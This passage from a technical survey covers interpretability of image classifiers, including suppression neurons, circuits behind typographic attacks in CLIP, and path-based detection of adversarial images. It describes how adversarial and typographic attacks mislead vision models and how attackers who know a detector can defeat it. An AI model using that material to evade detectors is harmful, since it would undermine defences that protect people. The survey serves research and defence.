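At (1, 1), x2 helps class A in two ways. It adds to A through b1, and it keeps b2, which favours B, at zero. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study this second kind of support. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. A negative weight on a detector of the concept, combined with positive input from elsewhere, can produce such a neuron. b2 has both, with −2 from a2 and +1 from a1, so it responds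 when x1 is present and x2 is weak or missing.

Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. In the trained network, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a red-and-blue channel and a negative weight from a green channel.

To look for the same thing in ImageNet models, they found the 100 images that most activated each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average activation again.

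| Model | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches reduced the activation by about 70 to 80%, while random patches reduced it by about 10%. Random patches disturb the image in a similar way, so the difference is good evidence of suppression. The evidence is weaker for the vision transformer, where activations fell by 0.10 with the least activating patches and 0.04 with random ones. Even the most activating patches lowered them slightly.

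Suppression seems especially useful for telling similar classes apart. In ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found channels that respond to one dog breed and are suppressed by features of another. For example, Leonberger features suppress a channel that responds to Border collies. They show only a few such channels, so it is unclear how much of the network works this way.

They suggest finding suppressing features either by computing the attribution for a class on images of other classes, where the suppressing feature is present, or by searching for inputs that lower a neuron's total before ReLU as far as possible. In the small network at (1, 1), only the search would reveal the link from x2 to b2. Integrated gradients for class B, starting from (0, 0), would miss it because b2 stays inactive along the whole path to (1, 1). At (1, 0.4), where b2 is slightly active, the same attribution gives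 x2 a score of −3.

An experiment with pictures of skin lesions shows why this matters when an input changes. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on data in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it and no malignant one did. They then used a standard correction, which penalises the network during training for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. The corrected network no longer used the patch as evidence for "benign" but still used it as evidence against "malignant", so it recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 17% of those with one.

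Penalising both effects raised the recognition of malignant lesions with an added patch from 17% to 43%. Without the patch, the network recognises 88%, so much of the suppression must remain. Hesse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the bias is removed, because the network's average accuracy on images without patches, 81%, now equals that of a network trained on unbiased data.

### Following single pixels through VGG-16

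Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, trace each pixel forward separately. They use VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 (83% accuracy) and on handwritten digits (98%). For each pixel, their algorithm

1. starts with the pixel's value, or its three colour values;
2. spreads the value over neighbouring positions at each convolutional layer, using the layer's filters rotated by 180 degrees with 1 added to every weight, and sums over the incoming channels;
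3. sets to zero every position where the network's own ReLU output on this image is zero;
4. keeps, if the user wishes, only the channels that are important for classification;
5. keeps, at each max-pooling layer, only the positions whose values the network passed on.

Adding up everything that reaches a channel gives the intensity of the pixel's pathway to that channel.

Rotating the filter is correct because its weights apply to a given pixel in reverse order across the output positions. Suppose a one-dimensional filter computes w1 · x(p − 1) + w2 · x(p) + w3 · x(p + 1) at each position p. The pixel at position 5 enters the output at position 4 with weight w3, at position 5 with w2, and at position 6 with w1. With the masks from steps 3 and 5, and without the added 1, the algorithm would give the exact sum of the pixel's path contributions. If it also started from a change in the pixel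 instead of the pixel's value, it would give the linear part of the change's effect.

The added 1 removes this meaning. Lyu and colleagues include it so that the pathway grows stronger from layer to layer, but it changes the weight of every path. In the small network at (1, 1), adding 1 to every existing weight raises the path totals from 2 to 16 for A and from 1 to 12 for B, so A's total goes from twice B's to only a third larger. Any weight between −1 and 0 also becomes positive, so a suppressing connection is counted as a supporting one.

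The distortion is worse in VGG-16 because its weights are much smaller. A neuron in the deeper layers sums 9 × 512 = 4,608 products, and typical weights there have magnitudes of a few hundredths. A supporting weight of 0.02 becomes 1.02, and a suppressing weight of −0.02 becomes 0.98. Every connection then counts almost equally, so the intensity is close to the pixel's value times the number of active paths from it to the channel. The intensity is therefore more like the path count of Lebeurrier and colleagues, who set every parameter to 1, than a contribution.

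Without the channel mask, the ten channels with the largest pathways in each layer were nearly the same as the ten most important channels for classification. But both rankings depend on where the network's neurons are active. A channel that is active at many positions tends to have a large total response, and it also receives many active paths, whatever its weights are. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the pathways carry the evidence for the class.

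Lyu and colleagues also assigned each pixel to the channels where its pathways were largest. In the shallow layers, the pixels of a car image fell into at least five groups, including the body of the car and the background. By the last pooling layer, there were typically only three groups. They then described each image by the fraction of its area assigned to each of the 5,696 channels in 18 layers. On 60 CIFAR-10 images, the differences in these descriptions between classes were statistically significant but not large (F = 2.98, with a significance threshold of 2.08).

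They used the same descriptions to study rotated images. Each of 297 groups contained an original image, a rotated copy that kept its predicted class, a rotated copy that changed class, and an ordinary image of the new class. The pathways of the original and its two copies were closer to one another than to the ordinary image's, even though one rotation had changed the prediction. Images with parts cropped away gave similar results. One would expect this if the descriptions depend mainly on the content of the image and only weakly on what decides the class.

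### Changes inside a vision transformer

Attention makes the forward calculation harder. An attention head computes a weighted average, Σ A(j) · v(j), where v(j) is what patch j has to pass on and A(j) is the attention it receives. If v′(j) is the new value, the head's output changes by

Σ A(j) · Δv(j) + Σ ΔA(j) · v′(j).

The first sum covers the new content weighted by the old attention, and the second covers the change in attention. Attention weights always sum to 1, so when a changed patch receives more attention, unchanged patches receive less. The effect is generally not exactly linear over any range of inputs.

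Researchers can restore some of the linearity by replacing parts of the model. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaces MLP blocks with transcoders, which are trained to approximate a block's output as a sum of features. Each transcoder keeps only the 1,024 strongest features. One feature's direct contribution to a later feature is linear as long as the later feature stays among those selected, so a change in the selection has the same effect as a ReLU switching on or off.

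Other work measures changes in the original model. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 images with slightly altered copies in a 12-layer ViT-B. It tracked the class token, an extra list of numbers that collects information from all the patches and is used to compute the logits. The class tokens for each image and its copy stayed similar in layers 0 to 2, diverged in layers 3 to 8, and separated sharply in layers 9 to 11. The late separation is partly to be expected, because each copy was altered to make its final representation match that of a different image. Still, a small difference in the first layers can become a large one in the last layers.

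In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) examine which image patches carry the effect. They added noise to an image, then restored the clean activation of one patch in one layer of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They measured the patch's importance in that layer by the share of the lost score that was recovered. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that restoring clean values tests whether a patch is sufficient, while inserting noisy ones would test whether it is necessary.

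Over 100 samples, a patch's importance was almost unrelated to its overlap with the object named in the text (correlation 0.062). Kumar S and colleagues conclude that important patches often lie outside the object. Several highly ranked patches had no overlap at all, but a patch with low overlap can still lie inside the box drawn around the object. They measure overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area of the patch and the box, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size has an overlap of only 0.05. Their main example, a patch that restored 72% of the score with an overlap of 0.049, could lie completely on the object.

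A patch's position is also a poor guide to where its information came from, because attention mixes information between patches in every layer. In a vision transformer trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) swapped activations between images with different counts. In the middle layers, patches containing an object also carried some information about the image's total object count.

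### Misleading text in an image

Added text is a useful test case because it is a visible change with a known effect. CLIP recognizes written words, so it may classify an image of a cat with the word "Goose" written across it as a goose. Żukowska et al. used Vi-CD to find the connections in OpenCLIP that produce this effect. They used the image with text as the original and the same image without text as the corrupted copy, so the search kept the connections that carry the effect of the text.

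They extracted circuits for 13 words that worked well as attacks, in three layouts: one large text, several small texts, and text along the border of the image, which they call a bezel. To test the circuits, they removed the effect of the text from the components that send signals along the circuit's connections. For each of these components, they averaged the difference between its normalised output with and without text, which gives a direction v. On a new image, they changed the component's output h to

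h − α · max(0, c) · v, with c = (h · v)/(v · v).

c measures how far h points in the direction of the text, and α sets the strength of the intervention. Setting α = 1 removes that part of h completely. The table gives the results before and after the intervention. Attack success is the share of images that the model assigns to the added word.

| | Large text | Small texts | Bezel |
|---|---|---|---|
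| Attack success | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
| Accuracy, images with text | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
| Accuracy, clean images | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska et al. chose the strength at which attack success had fallen by 90%, so that fall is part of the set-up, and the informative result is the accuracy lost on clean images. The loss is 1.2 points for large text and 7.2 points for the bezel, which they attribute to the bezel being a more intrusive change. A frame of text alters all the patches along the border, so the directions learned from it probably contain more than the effect of the words.

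The starting rates in the table don't all match a separate list in the paper, which gives each word's success rate without any intervention. For the 12 words with detailed results, the list averages 67% for the bezel, 61% for small texts and 39% for large text, but the table starts from about 39% in all three layouts. Żukowska et al. may have tested all three interventions on images with one large text. If so, the bezel column shows how well directions learned from bezels work against large text, and gives little evidence about defending against bezels.

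The control with random connections supports the view that the attack depends on the circuits. When Żukowska et al. applied the same procedure to an equal number of random connections, accuracy dropped about as much as it had with the circuit's connections, but attack success fell far less, and less consistently. With connections from outside the circuit, attack success hardly fell until the model was badly damaged, and strong interventions up to the middle layers raised it.

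A related test measured how often the model matches an ordinary photograph to a caption with an inserted dangerous word, such as the name of a weapon. Intervening on the circuits for three weapon classes reduced this rate from 11.7% to about 5.2%, while intervening on random connections, as a control, reduced it to about 9.0%. So about two fifths of the improvement came from intervening on connections regardless of which ones were chosen.

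### Where the text enters the prediction

Interventions on connections into the early layers were enough to reduce attack success substantially. This can be reconciled with *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), which places the effect in the second half of CLIP's layers. Its simple classifiers, trained to identify the added word from the class token, did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half, and were more than 99% accurate at the end. The model can process the letters early, in the patches where they appear, and copy the result to the class token much later. An intervention can stop the text at either stage, but a classifier given only the class token can detect the text only after it has been copied there.

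A few attention heads do most of the copying. Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and ranked the heads by how much of the class token's attention to the patches went to the text. They then switched off heads in that order, skipping any that did not help, until accuracy on clean images had dropped by one percentage point. The resulting circuit contained at most 10.1% of the heads. Gradually shifting these heads' attention from the patches to the class token itself weakened the attack, and shifting it back strengthened the attack. This graded effect in both directions is better evidence of the heads' role than a single removal would be.

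A head can look at text without passing on what it says. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore combine attention with content. For a given feature, they score patch j by

A(j) · (V(j) − F),

where V(j) is how strongly the patch carries the feature and F is the average of V over all patches, weighted by attention. The score is positive if more attention to the patch would strengthen the feature. They define the text-reading circuit as the smallest set of components for which an intervention restores accuracy on images with text and preserves it on clean ones. This is a different requirement from Vi-CD's, whose circuit has to reproduce the mistake when run alone.

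A second paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), learns a separate set of features for each head in the last fifth of the layers. It looks for heads whose features respond to images that have little in common except text, then stops those heads from passing patch information to the class token. One version does this for every image, and another only when a head's output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models on three sets of images that contain misleading text.

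| Intervention | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Hufe and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, every image | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, unusual outputs only | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The conditional version keeps most of the gain and loses almost no accuracy on clean images. On the largest model, it reduced that loss from 2.9 points to 0.4. A head that carries the effect of added text may also be useful on ordinary images, and a circuit found from the change alone doesn't show this.

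## Where the paths of adversarial and normal images separate

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, while a person still sees the original object. Attackers usually compute the alteration from the network's gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), for example, changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction makes the correct class less likely. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

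An adversarial image is almost identical to the original, but the network predicts another class for it. To find the layer at which the image leaves the path of its true class and the layer at which it joins the path of the wrong one, researchers extract a path for each image and compare the paths layer by layer.

In the small network, with x1 fixed at 1, lowering x2 from 0.4 to 0.3 changes the prediction from A to B. The logits go from A = 1.8 and B = 1.5 to A = 2.1 and B = 2.25. With θ = 0.5, the effective path is x1 → a1 → b1 → A before the change and x1 → a1 → b2 → B after it, so the paths separate in the second hidden layer. The whole change entered through x2 and a2, but neither path contains either one. The paths had to differ at the output because each is traced back from the predicted class.

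### Making the paths comparable

*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presents AEVis, a visual tool for comparing the paths of adversarial and normal images. In each layer, AEVis looks for a small set of channels that preserves the prediction, using activations and gradients to estimate the effect of removing the others. The researchers tried it on ResNet-101, which correctly classified 96.3% of 1,000 test photographs but only 0.9% of their adversarial copies.

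They compared 11 pictures of pandas with altered copies that the network classified as guenon monkeys. The similarity between the two groups' activations stayed near 1 through the lower layers, dropped clearly at one point, and fell to 0 towards the output. This answers the first question for one group of images, but the tool could not easily show where the path of the altered pandas joined that of the monkeys.

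Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in an extended paper with the same title, attribute misleading separations to interchangeable channels. They trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 and extracted two almost equally good paths for the same picture of a deer, each using a different channel that detected deer heads. If a search picks one of these channels for a normal image and the other for its altered copy, the paths seem to separate even though both images activate both channels.

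They therefore added a penalty for using different channels. For each image, the new version minimises

(p(x) − p(x; z))² + λ · Σ z(k) + γ · Σ ‖z − z(j)‖,

where p(x) is the full model's prediction, p(x; z) is the prediction with the gates z, and z(k) is the gate of channel k. The last sum runs over the images whose gates z(j) the search has already found. All gates lie between 0 and 1, so they can't amplify a channel as the gates of Wang and colleagues can. Cao and colleagues would have preferred to find the gates of all the images at once, but that search had difficulty keeping every predicted label. Instead they extract one path first, for example the adversarial image's, and hold it fixed while they extract the next.

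This penalty may be the only reason two paths share a channel, so a difference between paths is better evidence than a similarity. If the paths differ in spite of the penalty, the images probably need different channels. Some of the apparent joining could come from the method, although the penalty pulls the true class and the wrong class towards the adversarial image alike, so it doesn't favour a switch from one to the other.

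For a quantitative test, Cao and colleagues attacked ten images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and compared each misclassified image with its original and with 20 normal images of the wrong class. They counted a comparison as showing the expected pattern if the adversarial image's path moved further from the original's, relative to its distance from the wrong class, in each of the last eight layers. The table gives the average number of comparisons that showed this pattern among the one, three or five wrong-class images with the most similar paths.

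| Wrong-class images compared | Gates of Wang and colleagues | AEVis with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.209 |

The penalty helps, although the two methods tied on snakes, one of the ten classes tested separately, when only the most similar image counted. Even with the penalty, only about 4% of comparisons show the pattern that Cao and colleagues treat as characteristic of adversarial images. The criterion is strict, since one small reversal in eight layers is enough to fail it. If every step were an independent coin toss, 1 comparison in 256 would pass, so 4% is well above that crude baseline, but a smooth passage from one class's path to another's is still far from typical. Because nobody knows the true paths, the score depends on the assumption that the pattern exists, and methods score higher when they find it more often.

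### A panda classified as a monkey

AEVis is best known for a case study in which an expert from a team that had won two competitions on adversarial attacks used the tool to examine one of the altered panda images.

To find out why the network no longer recognised a panda, the expert opened a layer where the two paths had clearly separated and looked for the channel with the largest drop in activation. This channel detects round black shapes, such as a panda's ear or eye. It responded to the ear in the original photograph but not in the altered one. The expert then looked for the earlier channels that contributed most to the neurons covering the ear, and found one that detects boundaries between black and white, in the layer where the paths began to separate. That channel had detected the outline of the ear only in the original. Tracing back from two deeper layers led to the same channel.

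To find out why the network classified the altered image as a monkey, the expert started from the channel that contributed most to the wrong prediction. This channel detects monkeys, and it responded to the top right corner of the altered image. Further down, the expert traced the response through a channel for monkey faces to one for animal eyes. The corner contains a dark strip with a lighter patch on either side, which looks a little like a monkey's nose and cheeks. Liu and colleagues stopped at this explanation in the first version, but it can't be complete because the strip is also in the original photograph, where the face channel did not respond to it. According to the later analysis, the alteration also created a small spot that activated the eye channel, and the spot and the strip together resembled a face.

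A second case was similar. In a picture of a cannon, the network failed to detect the wheel, and channels for the net and throat of a racket responded to streaks on the ground and to the gun mount. The network classified the picture as a racket.

The point where the paths merge is not always clear. Liu and colleagues gave the altered panda to VGG-16, which had not been used to create the attack. The network classified it as a beagle, but they found no obvious layer at which the paths merged. They attributed this to the low probability the network gave to beagle, 0.46, compared with 0.75 to 1.0 for real beagles. In VGG-16, the black ear that ResNet-101 had failed to detect activated a channel for a dog's black nose.

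These explanations are plausible and specific, but they depend on one person's reading of what each channel detects, in two images chosen from 1,000.

### The same comparison with gates and effective paths

Wang and colleagues compared the gates they had learned for VGG-16. They altered an image in ten steps, then computed how strongly the altered image's gates in each layer correlated with those of the original and with those of 50 normal images of the wrong class. They show results for three attacks. When the attack made the network classify a tabby cat as a car wheel, the gates resembled the original's in the lower layers and those of car wheels in the upper layers. An untargeted attack that ended in "borzoi", a breed of dog, gave a similar result. When the wrong class was "tiger cat", no clear separation appeared, because the two kinds of cat use much the same channels.

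The results are curves for three examples, so we can't tell from them how often or exactly where the switch occurs. Part of the switch also follows from the method, because the search chooses gates that reproduce the predicted class. Two images with different predictions should therefore need different gates near the output, whatever caused the error.

Qiu, Leng and colleagues, who introduced the effective path in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, tested far more images and six attacks. Besides FGSM, these were a repeated version of it (BIM), DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, JSMA, which alters few pixels, the attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W), and a conspicuous patch placed on the image. For each layer, they measured the share of the connections in an image's path that also belong to the path of its predicted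 class:

similarity = connections in both paths / connections in the image's path.

The similarity over the whole network was almost always 1 for normal handwritten digits, even though the class paths came from other images, and mostly below 1 for adversarial digits. On AlexNet, all six attacks lowered the similarity in nearly the same pattern, with the largest drop in the middle of the network, where the convolutional layers give way to fully connected ones. On ResNet-50, the largest drop came in the last several layers.

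The way overlap is measured partly determines where it drops. An image's path and its class path start from the same output neuron, so they must match there. Near the input, class paths contain a larger share of all connections, at least in LeNet-5 and ResNet-50, so almost any image's path will overlap with them. Overlap can therefore fall furthest in the middle layers.

Qiu and colleagues also traced a path from the class with the second-highest logit. For this class, adversarial images matched the class path better than normal images did, the reverse of the result for the top class. The second-ranked class of an adversarial image is often its true class, so much of the original path is still active. This fits the panda case only in part. The altered image may activate the path of the wrong class while still activating that of the true one.

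### From a different path to the cause of the error

These comparisons don't show that the difference between the paths causes the misclassification. An experimenter could test that by patching individual activations from the original image into the run on the altered image.

The small network shows how the two can come apart. After x2 drops from 0.4 to 0.3, b1 has left the effective path and b2 has joined it:

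| Restored in the run with x2 = 0.3 | A | B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.1 | 2.25 | B |
| b1, from 1.3 to 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | B |
| b2, from 0.4 to 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.45 | A |
| a2, from 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | A |

Restoring b2 corrects the prediction, and so does restoring a2, which belongs to neither path. Restoring b1, the neuron that dropped out of the path, does not correct it.

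Cao and colleagues call the missed boundary the root cause of the panda's misclassification, but they inferred this from contributions and did not test it by restoring the boundary channel. Restoring it might correct the classification, or the falsely detected monkey face might still be enough to cause the error. The previous section's interventions on misleading text come closer to a causal test, because blocking the circuit's connections made the attack fail much more often than blocking random connections did.

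### Using the difference to detect attacks

A detector can work without identifying the cause, as long as adversarial images look different from normal ones inside the network. Detecting adversarial images was the main practical use of extracted paths for several years. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random normal one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

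Wang and colleagues trained standard classifiers on the gates of normal and adversarial images, using 1, 5 or 10 images per ImageNet class. The AUC ranged from 0.879 to 0.919, compared with 0.847 for an earlier method. They tested only targeted attacks, because untargeted ones mostly change the prediction to a similar class, where the gates overlap too much.

Qiu and colleagues used only two similarities per layer, one for the predicted class and one for the runner-up, and combined them in a weighted sum. For untargeted attacks, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 on handwritten digits. On ImageNet it was mostly 0.85 to 0.86 with AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 with ResNet-50, with a low of 0.82 for BIM. A targeted C&W attack on AlexNet was easier to detect, at 0.94, presumably because reaching a particular class takes a larger change. The detector also worked on kinds of attack missing from its training data,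 while a weighted sum of gates did poorly on them.

For most attacks on AlexNet, tracing further back than the last three layers did not improve detection. The detector therefore depends mainly on how the network reaches its decision near the output, and gives little information about where the alteration first took effect. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020), a successor to this work, found that a more complete path can make detection worse. Accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.94 as θ increased from 0.1 to 0.5, then fell to 0.91 at θ = 0.9, because larger class paths overlap more.

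Wang, Hu and Su tried their class sub-networks on the same task. They took an existing detector and gave it activations from the sub-networks instead of the full model. The detector is based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations lie from the nearest class average, relative to their normal spread. The table gives the AUC in percent, first with the full model and then with the sub-networks. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

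| Images | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.92 → 99.97 | 99.59 → 99.17 | 91.53 → 91.91 | 95.85 → 96.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.77 → 99.81 | 96.72 → 96.95 | 83.93 → 82.44 | 91.65 → 94.41 |
| SVHN | 99.63 → 99.54 | 97.14 → 97.24 | 95.46 → 95.82 | 92.13 → 93.63 |

The sub-networks did better in nine of twelve comparisons, but the average gain is under half a point and comes entirely from the C&W attack. They were slightly worse on average over the other three attacks. The largest loss is on CIFAR-100 with DeepFool, and it grew to more than four points (81.95 to 77.80) when the detector was trained only on FGSM images. In the same test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, DeepFool detection improved by 4.4 and 6.6 points. So class sub-networks do not reliably make adversarial images easier to separate from normal ones.

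### Attackers who know the detector

All these scores come from attacks designed to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both, and many detectors that do well against the first kind of attack fail against the second. In an extreme case, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) took a detector that looks for unusual logits, trained it on adversarial images made to imitate normal logits, and then attacked it again. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 1.7% of the images.

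Not every detector fails this badly under attack. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), an attack on a Mahalanobis detector made it miss 25.7% of the adversarial images it had previously caught. The figure for the paper's own detector was 16.5%.

The main evidence for path detectors comes from Gan and colleagues' test of their own detector, Ptolemy. They couldn't attack the path directly because the ranking of connections has no useful gradient. Instead, they altered an image until its activations in the last n layers of AlexNet were close to those of a normal image from another class. Detection became less accurate as they matched more layers, but with only three layers matched, Ptolemy caught these images more easily than ordinary attacks. They conclude that Ptolemy withstands attackers who know how it works.

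The test supports only a weaker conclusion. Matching every activation is much harder than what an attacker has to do, which is only to keep the largest contributions in the right places. A more direct attack might need a smaller change and succeed more often. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried attacks tailored to them. Nobody outside the original group seems to have published a comparable attack on a path detector, so its resistance remains largely untested.

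The attack that Islam and colleagues studied changes an image so that its final representation in a vision transformer imitates another image's. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) reports that unnoticeable changes to a medical image can be enough to do this. A detector that reads only the final representation would have little evidence for telling adversarial images from normal ones.

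Work on path-based detection continues on a small scale. In *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier versions as slow and unstable across attacks. Their path has one neuron per layer. They start from a random path, swap one neuron at a time, and keep the swap if the path then catches more abnormal images, with the threshold set to let 95% of normal images through. They then combine several such paths by voting. The search requires examples of abnormal images in advance. It selects neurons that help separate abnormal images from normal ones, whether or not those neurons contribute to the prediction, so the resulting paths serve as a detector and no longer explain the class.

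Other recent work doesn't use paths. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that Mahalanobis and similar detectors often perform worse on deeper networks and more complex images. *FeatureLens* (2025) ignores the classifier's internals and computes 51 numbers from the image itself. It also cites theoretical work according to which detecting adversarial images is about as hard as classifying them correctly. If that is right, choosing better paths won't make detection easy.

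### Interference between features

The panda story assumes that an attack hides a feature of the true class or imitates one of the wrong class. Research from 2025 and 2026 describes a different route. A network often represents more features than a layer has dimensions, which means that their directions have to overlap. This is called superposition. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

a(j) + Σ a(i) · (v(j) · v(i)), summed over the other features i,

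where a(i) is the strength of feature i and v(i) is its direction. The sum is interference. It stays small on normal inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate unusual combinations.

Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents cat as (1, 0), dog as (0, 1) and fox as (−0.6, 0.8). An image with 1 unit of cat evidence and 0.8 of dog gets logits of 1 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.04 for fox. Adding 0.2 units of fox evidence changes them to 0.88, 0.96 and 0.24, so the network predicts dog. The evidence for cat and dog hasn't changed, and fox still has the lowest logit. Someone comparing paths would see the dog's path replace the cat's, and might look for a falsely detected dog feature that doesn't exist.

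In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in small linear networks where they could calculate the best attack. The attacks they found by following gradients pointed close to the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave the hidden layer as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Because they controlled the overlap between features directly, this is causal evidence, though only for networks much simpler than an image classifier.

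They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. From the output weights, they predicted how an attack from one class to another should change the logits of all the remaining classes. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and estimated changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network classified just 58.7% of normal images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the predictions were better for the less accurate network. Strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

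Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, and that other weaknesses may matter more in networks with spare capacity. Their measurements on image classifiers cover only the output weights. Extending them to the middle layers, where AEVis located the missed ear, would first require a reliable way to identify the features there.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they report only that adversarial training reduced superposition, which leaves open whether reducing superposition would make a real classifier more robust. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*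 (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop features that small changes can easily disturb, so fewer features share the space. On average, the features that the networks dropped interfered more with others than the ones they kept.

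## Whether a sub-network still matches the model when the input changes

Researchers usually measure faithfulness on a finite list of images, which leaves out most of the infinitely many slightly different neighbours of each image. A sub-network can match the model on an image and fail on some of its neighbours, as the set a1, a2 and b1 did in the small network once x2 fell below 0.5.

Testing some of the neighbouring inputs as well can still miss a mismatch. Suppose x1 and x2 may each differ from 1 by up to 0.4. The missing neuron b2 switches on only where x1 is more than twice x2. Those inputs form a triangle in one corner of the square of possible inputs and cover 1/64 of its area. A test of 44 random inputs from the square has an even chance of missing the triangle. With thousands of pixel values, the inputs that expose a mismatch can make up a far smaller fraction of the region.

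### Faithful over a whole region

Hadad and colleagues therefore prove the match for all inputs in a region at once. They start from a few images and a radius ε. The region Z contains every input whose pixel values all lie within ε of those of one of the images. A sub-network is input-robust if

|logit from the sub-network on z − logit from the full model on z| ≤ δ, for every z in Z,

where δ is a chosen tolerance and everything outside the sub-network has a fixed value, zero in their experiments. Their general definition compares all the outputs, but the main experiments compare only the logit of the correct class.

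In the small network, the set a1, a2 and b1 lacks only b2, so its logit A is too low by 2·b2. For inputs within ε of (1, 1), the total for b2 is largest at the corner (1 + ε, 1 − ε), where it equals 3ε − 1. b2 therefore stays at zero, and the match is exact, up to ε = 1/3. With a tolerance of 0.5, the set is input-robust up to ε = 5/12, or about 0.42.

Finding the worst input in a larger network takes a program called a neural network verifier. Given a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, it tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the region. A verifier examines one network, while faithfulness compares two, so Hadad and colleagues join them:

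1. Copy the sub-network and fix everything missing from the copy at its patching value.
2. Feed the same input to the full model and the copy.
3. Place their logits side by side, which gives 20 outputs for ten classes.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that the two logits for the correct class never differ by more than δ.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes upper and lower bounds for each neuron, layer by layer, as linear functions of the input. These bounds are exact for a ReLU that stays active or inactive throughout the input region, but approximate for one that can switch. If the final bounds are too loose, the verifier picks a neuron that can switch, splits the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive, and bounds each separately. The number of cases can double with every split, so proofs can take a long time.

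Joining the full model and the sub-network at a shared input gives much tighter bounds on the difference between their outputs. With ε = 0.3 in the small network, logit A equals x1 + x2 in both and ranges from 1.4 to 2.6, so bounding each separately can't rule out a difference of 1.2. In the joined network, x1 + x2 cancels, and the difference is exactly 0 because the total for b2 never rises above −0.1.

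### How often sampled sub-networks hold

To extract a sub-network, Hadad and colleagues start with the full model and work back from the last layers, trying to remove each filter or neuron once. They remove one only if the verifier can prove that the condition still holds without it. For comparison, they run the same search with a simple check on the images themselves, usually three from one class.

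The experiments used four small networks. Three are classifiers, for CIFAR-10 images, MNIST handwritten digits and GTSRB German traffic signs. The fourth, TaxiNet, takes an image of a runway and outputs a control value for a taxiing aircraft instead of class scores. The table gives averages over at least 100 sub-networks per dataset. A sampled sub-network counts as meeting the condition only if the verifier can prove afterwards that it does.

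| Images | ε | δ | Parts kept, sampled | Parts kept, proved | Sampled sub-networks that held | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
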